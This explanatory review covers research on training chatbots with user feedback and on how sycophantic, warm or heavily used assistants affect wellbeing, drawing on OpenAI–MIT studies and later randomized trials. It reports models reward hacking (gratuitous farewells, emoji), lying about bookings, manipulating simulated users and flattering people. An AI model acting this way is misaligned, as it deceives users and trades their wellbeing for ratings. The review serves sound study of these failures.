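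In April 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4o with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then chose among versions partly by their A/B test results.

### What user feedback can fix

Developers have good reasons to keep using the feedback. Companies have traditionally relied on paid annotators who judge replies by written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that these annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. Even in its account of the problems with GPT-4o, OpenAI says thumbs ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

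Low ratings may be more informative than high ones. Irvine and colleagues found that conversations were 9.8% longer when they selected replies likely to receive at least three stars out of four, but only 1.2% longer when they selected replies likely to receive all four. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than seeking the best ratings, although the researchers judged the result only by conversation length.

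Data from real use also reveals faults that a company didn't anticipate. Meta found that its characters were answering Hindi speakers in English, partly because its preference model favored English replies. It collected new training examples from the failures, and the error rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Over the project, the rate at which the characters wrongly refused requests fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. Users can easily recognize a reply in the wrong language or a needless refusal, so their reactions are good evidence of these faults.

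Relying only on annotators wouldn't remove the risk of flattery. Williams and colleagues point out that a model can also learn to exploit annotators' weaknesses, though it usually knows nothing about individual annotators and so can't tailor its replies to them. The test by Sharma and colleagues showed that even a preference model trained partly for honesty may fail to discourage replies that could undermine a user's judgment.

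### Attempts to limit reward hacking

Mixing user feedback with other rewards reduces the damage, but it also reduces the gain. In the heart experiment, cutting the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 kept about a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. Replies containing "bye" were still nearly three times as common as in the baseline. Each reward also applied to its own set of prompts, so a pointless farewell could earn a high heart score without a helpfulness score to offset it. Han and colleagues suggest a constraint, which they had not tried, under which predicted hearts would count only if the reply also scored high on helpfulness. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was leaving, but not when the user had typed gibberish.

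Nie and colleagues decided not to use predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They noticed that users often skipped the button when the assistant asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer. A model trained on those ratings would learn to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery was common. The researchers therefore used the predictions only as an additional score for choosing training examples. This limits the pressure on the model to earn thumbs-up but doesn't eliminate it, because the predictions still influence which examples the model learns from.

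They also found that correcting the scoring model may not be enough. In one experiment, they removed all emoji from the replies before scoring them, so adding emoji could not raise the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A company therefore needs to check what its assistant writes as well as which replies score well.

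With simulated users, adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's results on standard tests, which could give a company false confidence. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the assistant to stop lying about successful bookings and instead try to talk users out of traveling, which was harder for the second model to recognize as harmful.

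Slingshot AI rejects any prompt that does worse on its automated safety or sycophancy checks, however much the prompt improves retention. This rule depends on the quality of the checks, and small increases in sycophancy that they miss could build up over several cycles. Zhu and colleagues kept no group of users on the original prompt, so they can't directly compare the first and last versions in live use.

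Sharma and colleagues identify the focus on short-term preferences as a weakness of most preference data, but feedback over a longer period is harder to use and may not prevent manipulation. Han and colleagues warn that distant outcomes such as retention are hard to predict from a single reply. Williams and colleagues tried to train over as many as ten steps of a conversation, but the training was too unstable to show a clear effect. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective if the feedback remains exploitable, because a model could then benefit from influencing a user over many turns.

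A longer period helps only if the company measures the right outcome at the end. For Ash, that might be reduced symptoms of depression, but Zhu and colleagues say that such changes are too slow and costly to measure after every revision. The company instead selects for users returning the next day, even though a person who is recovering may have less reason to come back.

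## What the OpenAI–MIT studies found about heavy use

A developer can easily count visits and messages, but those counts don't show whether users feel lonelier or see less of their friends after a month. In March 2025, a few weeks before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of both use and wellbeing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) looked at how people were already using the product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Many of the same researchers worked on both studies.

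In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more ended the month worse off on average. But they had chosen how much to use it, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT was the cause. Fang and colleagues have revised their paper since March, and its abstract no longer reports that some versions of the chatbot were better for people than others.

### Emotional conversations among voice users

Phang and colleagues wanted to measure how often people turn to ChatGPT for comfort or company, without having staff read private conversations. They wrote 25 automated classifiers, each of which uses a language model to look for one kind of emotional content. Five check a conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. The other 20 look for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user "honey". These run only if a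 related theme is detected, so cues can be missed when the first step makes a mistake.

The researchers applied the classifiers to more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". That figure probably counts classifications, since the full paper reports roughly 36 million of them.

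A conversation can activate a classifier without being harmful. For example, someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce and gets sensible advice could activate several. None of the classifiers listed in the paper checks whether the assistant's praise or agreement was deserved, so the results provide little evidence about sycophancy.

The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. Phang and colleagues defined "power users" as people who were among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study. They compared these people with a random sample of voice users and analyzed only the spoken conversations of both groups.

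Power users had more emotional conversations by every measure, and the rate for some cues, such as pet names, was more than twice as high. But among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most activated most of the classifiers for emotional cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth of users activated them regularly, and a few people activated a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

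The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the 600 people in the top tenth for seeking support may not be the same 600 whom ChatGPT most often called by pet names. The findings also cover only heavy voice users, so they don't mean that a tenth of all ChatGPT users are emotionally attached to it.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses in November 2024, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from the comparison group. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. Only a minority of either group held these views. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who never used the site.

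About 400 survey respondents spoke mainly English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues, which suggests that the classifiers detect something users would recognize in themselves. However, the sample was small and self-selected.

The researchers followed the power users for up to three months. For each person who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that activated each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or falling and a few rose, so most power users didn't become steadily more emotional with ChatGPT during the study. But tracking began only after a person had reached the top 1,000, so it would have missed any attachment formed before then. For the few people whose emotional use increased, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in the person's life caused it.

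### How the trial worked

Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 adults in the United States, and 981 completed the study. Participants received a special ChatGPT account, agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and earned $100 for finishing. Together they had 31,857 conversations, slightly more than one per person per day.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received a non-personal one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. About 109 people finished in each of the nine combinations.

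The two voices used the same model with different system prompts. The engaging version was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions when that felt right. The neutral version was instructed to be formal and efficient and to keep its emotions in check. Neither prompt included instructions to agree with users, praise them or keep them talking. The trial therefore tested a more expressive manner, and its results may not hold for flattery.

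Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes, and the researchers averaged the answers to produce one score for each.

| Outcome | What the questionnaire covers | Range | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feelings of isolation | 1–4 | Lower |
| Socialization | Contact with family and friends | 0–5 | Higher |
| Emotional dependence | Intense longing, loss of autonomy and other signs of unhealthy attachment | 1–5 | Lower |
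| Problematic use | Preoccupation with ChatGPT, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control | 1–5 | Lower |

The researchers measured loneliness and socialization before the trial began, but they first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week. If people became attached to the chatbot during that week and stayed attached, the attachment would be part of their starting score and wouldn't show up as a change.

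Fang and colleagues report average daily use of 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. These averages are close to the required five minutes a day, and Phang and colleagues observed that most participants aimed only to meet the requirement. A small number far exceeded it.

Part of the gap between text and voice may come from the way the researchers estimated time. They counted the time between two messages if the person sent the second within a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise. If someone spent 90 seconds reading a reply and typing a long question, only 15 would count. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate use and may do so more for text. The comparison between the two voices is more reliable, and it showed 36 seconds a day (11%) more use of the engaging version.

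### What changed between the two versions

The March results came from regressions that compared modes and conversation types while controlling for how long people had used the chatbot. Fang and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, and the MIT Media Lab's page for the study now has the new abstract, under the title *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The table compares the new abstract with the March findings as Phang and colleagues summarized them.

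| Subject | March 2025 | October 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | At equal use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and had less dependence and problematic use than people in the text group. Longer use of the neutral voice went with less socializing and more problematic use. | No significant effect detected |
| Conversation type | At equal use, personal conversations went with more loneliness but less dependence and problematic use than open-ended ones. These differences faded with longer use. | No significant effect detected |
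| Amount of use | People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier and socialized less, and the heaviest users also became more dependent. | People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. |

The revised abstract is the one to rely on. OpenAI's summary still contains the March finding that brief use of voice modes was associated with better wellbeing and prolonged daily use with worse outcomes. Some stored copies of the trial paper labeled as the second version may also contain the March text. A reader can identify the revised abstract by its statement that the researchers detected no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

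The new abstract contains no explanation for the changed results, but there were reasons to doubt the earlier comparisons. For example, controlling for use can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the assigned mode can affect how much people use the chatbot.

Suppose that neither text nor voice affects loneliness. Each group has 100 people, and half of each group have a difficult month, which leaves them with a loneliness score of 2.5. The others score 1.5, so both groups average 2.0. In the text group, the people having a difficult month use the chatbot for ten minutes a day, and the rest use it for five. In the voice group, the 50 people having a difficult month also use it for ten minutes, but so do 25 of the others because they enjoy talking to it.

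An analyst who compares only the ten-minute users will find an average loneliness of 2.5 with text and 2.17 with voice. Voice will seem to reduce loneliness only because it led some contented people to use the assistant for longer. Controlling for starting scores wouldn't fully remove this bias if the difficult month began after the trial did. Comparing everyone assigned to each mode, regardless of use, would correctly show no difference.

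The number of comparisons is another reason for doubt. The trial compared two voices with text, and two conversation types with a third, on each of four outcomes, which makes 16 tests. If no condition had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold would still be 56%. The actual chance would be different because the trial's outcomes overlap. Still, a few significant results among many tests are weak evidence unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

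### Whether heavy use or isolation came first

In both versions of the paper, people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Long conversations may have replaced time with friends, or people who were already seeing less of their friends may have turned to ChatGPT (reverse causation).

Phang and colleagues found some evidence that participants with less social contact at the start used the chatbot longer, but the correlation was only −0.09. The correlation between use and the change in socialization over the month was stronger, at −0.217. If the people who began with little contact had also lost the most, their initial isolation might have explained why heavy users did worse.

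People who started with little contact tended to gain some, and those who started with a lot tended to lose some (the correlation between starting score and change was −0.069). Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average when measured again. For example, a person who fills in the first questionnaire after an unusually quiet month will probably report more contact the next time, even if ChatGPT has no effect.

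A standard formula estimates what the correlation between use and change would be among people with the same starting score:

(−0.217 − (−0.09 × −0.069)) / √((1 − 0.09²) × (1 − 0.069²)) ≈ −0.225.

The correlation becomes slightly stronger after accounting for initial socialization, so initial differences don't explain it. Phang and colleagues also report that longer use predicted less socializing in the trial's regressions, which controlled for how much people socialized at the start.

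This makes the simplest form of reverse causation less likely, but a drop in social contact during the study could still lead to heavier use. A participant whose closest friend moves away in the second week will see fewer people and may spend more evenings talking to ChatGPT. They would then end the month as a heavy user with less social contact, and their questionnaire from the first day couldn't account for the change. An illness or a breakup could have the same effect. Loneliness and heavy use can also reinforce each other, if a lonely person starts using the chatbot more and then has less time for other people.

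In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of the emotional cues appeared between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned the mode at random, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations, and the assistant's text replies contained more emotional cues than its replies in either voice. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. These people may also choose to use ChatGPT for longer, so self-selection may also distort comparisons of heavy and light users.

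The current abstract reports that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, had higher dependence and problematic use. The direction of causation is again unclear, because trust may lead to dependence, but dependence may also lead people to describe a chatbot as more trustworthy.

Part of the association between heavy use and problematic use may result from what the questionnaire covers, which is loss of control and preoccupation with ChatGPT. People who use the chatbot only for their required five minutes have little reason to report either. Measures of loneliness and contact with friends depend less directly on the amount of use, so their association with heavy use is more informative.

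### How large the association is

A correlation of −0.217 is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 981, but it is not large. Its square is 0.047, so differences in how long people used ChatGPT account for about 5% of the variation in how their socialization changed. A developer could not predict that change well from usage time alone.

To turn the correlation into points on the 0–5 socialization scale, one has to multiply it by the standard deviation of the changes. Suppose that this was 0.6 points. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would then have a change about

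0.217 × 0.6 = 0.13 points

lower than an average user's. The score is an average of six questions, so this amounts to moving less than one step down on one question. A very heavy user, three standard deviations above average, would score about 0.39 points lower, which is roughly two steps on one question or one step on each of two.

This assumes that each extra minute is associated with the same decline, but the relationship may be steeper among the heaviest users. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by total use, the heaviest groups had statistically significant declines in socialization and increases in dependence and problematic use. Among people who could talk about anything, the share of conversations that were casual chat or small talk grew more than any other as use increased.

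### The missing comparison and the people who left

Over the four weeks, participants on average became less lonely and socialized less. The trial had no control group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. If the study began just after a holiday season, for example, people might have seen fewer relatives by the end whether or not they used a chatbot. Answering daily questionnaires about their feelings could also have affected them. Phang and colleagues list the lack of a control group among the things they would change.

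Random assignment can show whether one version of the chatbot was better or worse for people than another, but not whether all of them were good or bad. If every version had reduced loneliness by the same amount, the comparison would have shown no difference.

The trial also lost 61% of the people it recruited. To count as finishing, a participant had to complete the main surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row, and have at least ten conversations in the assigned mode. These rules ensure that participants used the chatbot, but they also exclude people because of things that happened after assignment. If the engaging voice upset one person in twenty and they all quit, the remaining participants' data would not show it.

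The nine groups were similar in size at the end, and the smallest had 99 people. If they were also similar in size at the start, this suggests that no group lost far more people than the others. The kinds of people who stayed may still have differed between groups.

The people who finished also differ from ordinary users. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and many had to discuss a set topic with a voice they hadn't chosen. Phang and colleagues expected these conditions to reduce emotional use and thought 28 days might be too short to detect meaningful changes. Later studies have followed people for longer or assigned them to go without a chatbot.

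### What the engaging voice result means for a launch

People assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT the most on average, and the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was an engaging voice with a free choice of topic. But the revised analysis detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, so the trial gives no evidence that making the assistant more expressive harmed people.

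The trial doesn't establish that the engaging voice was safe, because it could have missed a modest effect. With 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores could improve that somewhat, but smaller effects would still be easy to miss.

The extra time people spent with the engaging voice was too small to test whether time itself causes harm. Suppose that the whole association between use and declining socialization were causal, and that daily use had a standard deviation of three minutes. The engaging voice added 0.6 minutes a day compared with the neutral one, or 0.2 standard deviations. The expected harm would be

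0.2 × 0.217 = 0.04 standard deviations.

Detecting an effect that small would take about 8,000 people in each group. Even the 1.81-minute gap between text and the engaging voice would produce a difference of only about 0.13 standard deviations. The lack of a detected effect is therefore compatible with heavy use being harmless and with it causing all of the associated decline.

Harm to a small group would also barely change the average, as with the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The platform study gives some reason to expect this pattern, since emotional use was concentrated among a few people. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend studying the heaviest users separately.

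A launch team shouldn't treat time spent as a sign of wellbeing. If average use rises by a minute a day after an update, the trial gives no reason to think users are better off, because people who used ChatGPT more tended to do worse. The team also shouldn't multiply the extra minute by the trial's correlation and report the result as harm caused by the update. To learn how the update affects wellbeing, the team would need to measure wellbeing directly in randomly assigned groups.

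In the trial, the engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users didn't clearly become more emotional in return. Fang and colleagues didn't test flattery or attempts to delay a goodbye, which could affect people differently.

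## What later studies found over weeks and months

Since the OpenAI–MIT trial, researchers have followed chatbot users for up to a year to find out whether a chatbot that people enjoy also leaves them better off. The most useful studies for judging an assistant's character randomly assign people to versions that behave differently and ask everyone to use their version about the same amount.

One large trial tested a sycophantic assistant for three weeks, and another tested an affectionate one for four. People rated both assistants above more reserved versions, but neither improved their general wellbeing. Neither trial found serious harm to the average user. The year-long studies were surveys, in which people chose how much to use a chatbot.

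### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 US adults. They preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

Every version of the assistant ran on GPT-4o. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the sycophantic version to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral version, they had GPT-4o write a reply and then used a second request to remove any validating language, because models like it tend to affirm people without being asked. Cheng and colleagues had compared flattery with consistent criticism, so the neutral version makes this study a fairer test of the effect of flattery.

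The first three studies covered single conversations. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. They wanted understanding and validation much more from people close to them, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the next study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions. They rated the sycophantic version higher for understanding and validation, and about the same for information. Its advantage was therefore in the kinds of support people mainly look for from friends and family.

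In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the versions and then predicted how a conversation about the same problem would go with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call values around 0.2 small.

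In the fourth study, the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic version, the neutral version, a version that challenged their reasoning, or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do harm. The assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations.

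After their sessions, people in the sycophantic group reported feeling more understood than people in either of the other chatbot groups. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward, and were more inclined to act on the advice. The sycophantic version kept its lead in these ratings throughout the trial, and the feeling of being understood grew. But the researchers' content analysis found that its advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user. A company that ran the same test for three weeks and looked only at session ratings would have had no reason to stop preferring the sycophantic version.

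The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social contact than the neutral group (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a 7-point scale, *d* = 0.20). People in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The sycophantic version also narrowed by 0.37 points, on a 7-point scale, the gap between how inclined people were to ask the assistant for personal advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family.

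Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the assistant set a standard that their friends and relatives had trouble meeting. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, this difference was only 0.13 points, and it statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned which assistant people used but not how understood they felt. They also considered whether the assistant had turned people against those they were in conflict with, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

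The difference in satisfaction is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a small effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. It could matter only if it is real and lasts, and they don't know whether it would grow or level off after three weeks.

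There are also reasons to wait for another trial before relying on this result. The researchers preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their main predictions. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice differed significantly from the neutral group. Feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person did not. General emotional wellbeing didn't differ between the chatbot versions either.

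The comparison also doesn't show whether the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction or the neutral version raised it. The group without a chatbot could have served as a baseline, but the researchers collected satisfaction ratings during the trial, and that group completed only the first and last surveys.

The strength of a person's social network made no detectable difference to the primary outcomes, and neither did an agreeable personality or prior trust in AI advice. If that is right, a company couldn't avoid any harmful effects just by identifying lonely users.

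In the fifth study, 500 people had three exchanges with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Even when they could compare the versions, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, when equal popularity would have given each a third. The other 45.4% chose one of the less flattering versions. People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often called its advice objective.

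### Four weeks with an affectionate assistant

An assistant can act like a friend without agreeing with everything the user says. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this behavior, which they call relationship-seeking, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). It includes humor, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience, and signs of interest in the user. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

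The researchers controlled the behavior with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. They multiplied the vector by a number from −1 to +1. Higher values made the model warmer, negative values made it colder and more formal, and 0 left it unchanged. This gave them finer control than a prompt would, and users couldn't easily talk the model out of its assigned manner.

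The main trial had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of past chats. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

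Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100. They didn't find them more helpful. The appeal also wore off. After the first session, the warm versions led by 11 points on engagement. Their ratings then fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so that by the twentieth session the lead was

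11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points.

If the ratings had kept changing at this rate, the lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, though nobody has tested this. A company that measured only the first session would have found an advantage almost three times as large as the one after a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers use in training overstate how much people will like this behavior later.

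People became more attached to the warm versions even as they enjoyed them less. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with cold versions, and at the end of the month they were more interested in having an AI companion. Kirk and colleagues compare this with research on addiction, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. Sadness rose in all groups over the month, and somewhat faster with warm versions. But most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect their reaction to the ending more than growing attachment.

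The trial doesn't show whether attachment would make people return more often, because participants had to talk to the assistant every weekday. The closest it came to a behavioral test was letting people spend extra time saying goodbye at the end. Of all participants, 44% did so, and the share was highest for the moderately warm version, but the average difference between the warm and cold versions was not significant.

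Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own, because if both trends were pure noise, a quarter of people would land in each of the four possible groups. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. For every 11 people given a warm version and emotional topics instead of a cold version and political topics, about one more showed it.

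Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth multiplier of about 0.5, and the warmest version was less popular. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to grade replies and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was as warm as their model at about 0.28. If real products follow the same curve, making such an assistant a little warmer would raise both its ratings and its users' attachment.

None of this had a measurable effect on wellbeing. After a month, people with warm and cold versions differed by an estimated 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, a score based on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Fang and colleagues also detected no effect of the assigned chatbot in the OpenAI–MIT trial, but with their smaller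 sample they could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues can rule out an average effect of that size over four weeks.

The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. A company that asked users how they felt after each chat would have recorded a gain that never showed up in their general wellbeing.

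The topic of conversation made slightly more difference than warmth did. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group missed a benefit more than that it was directly harmed, but they had not randomly assigned people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

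### Memory and familiarity

Kirk and colleagues' trial tested the effect of memory, which could plausibly make an assistant more flattering or harder to give up. People clearly noticed when the model remembered them and saw it as slightly more like a friend, but memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the model or on their wellbeing.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), tested personalization more directly. Over five days, 992 people talked daily about relationships with a model that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that knew nothing about them. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how competent, useful and close the model seemed. But personalization did affect people's attitudes and behavior when they sought advice and shared information.

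Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Suppose a company adds memory to its assistant and finds that users feel closer to it a week later. Some or all of that change might have come from using the assistant for another week. To isolate the effect of memory, the company would need to compare these users with a group that used the assistant without memory over the same days.

Before the main study, Akbulut and colleagues ran a pilot with 119 people and saw the model escalate the emotional content of conversations. They rewrote its instructions for all groups to prevent this, so their findings apply to an assistant they had already checked for this problem.

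### Surveys that followed people for a year

A month may be too short for a chatbot to change someone's friendships. Surveys can cover longer periods, but they bring back the problem of reverse causation.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to work out whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship came first by surveying the same people over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the researchers surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times, four months apart, and that 979 people completed every survey. In each survey, 26% to 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

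People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next. Increases in use also tended to come before increases in isolation. But when the researchers replaced their single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

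Folk and Dunn also asked about events such as breakups and relocations, which could have affected both loneliness and chatbot use, but no survey can cover every such event. They call their analyses exploratory. Folk told 404 Media that the pattern suggests a feedback loop, but he cautioned against calling it a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could explain the pattern.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with lower wellbeing. Through this indirect route, a person one standard deviation above average in initial intensity would be expected to score only 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing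 at the second survey. Initial use didn't directly predict lower wellbeing after the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later use.

Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots may displace time with other people. In the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives

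−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

which is again very small. All three measurements in this chain came from the same survey, so it can't show their order. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no reduction in time spent with others, although displacement might take longer than that or depend on companion apps in particular.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also surveyed Character.AI users. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. The study surveyed users only once, so it can't establish that AI companions worsen loneliness, as the headline suggests they may.

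The study's measure of "intensity" is also hard to match to a metric on a company's dashboard because it averages seven answers, including daily time on Character.AI, whether users would be sorry to lose their chatbots and whether they feel out of touch without them. A high score could reflect long daily use, strong attachment or both. The researchers also analyzed chat logs donated by 237 participants. Donors had lower wellbeing than other participants, and the supplement is inconsistent about whether they were more or less intensive users. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but the correction is reliable only if they modeled correctly who donates.

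### Whether a companion is better than none

The most favorable evidence comes from trials that gave some people a companion chatbot and others something else to do. These trials deal with the problem that lonely people seek chatbots out, but they can't show which traits of an assistant are good for people unless they also compare different chatbots.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found that a session with an AI companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The companion also consistently reduced loneliness over a week of use. People underestimated how much it would help them, so those who could benefit may not try it.

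In another experiment, the researchers compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot limited to basic tasks. The relief depended especially on whether people felt heard. This is evidence for a warm and attentive manner, and a company that trained it out to avoid sycophancy could lose something valuable. Feeling heard is also close to the feeling of being understood that Ibrahim and colleagues found in their sycophantic group, so a high score on it could come from good listening or from unearned agreement.

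The effect may not last. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either chatting daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another student they didn't know, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling. But only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain why chatting with it didn't reduce loneliness.

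These findings may be compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues. Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely if researchers ask them right after a chat. Her trial measured loneliness with a standard questionnaire before the two weeks and again on the fifteenth day, so it would miss relief that had faded by then. The participants also differed. Students have many chances to meet people, and Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks a companion might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults.

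In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report a larger and more positive effect on their social lives, but their scores on the separate social health questionnaire didn't show it.

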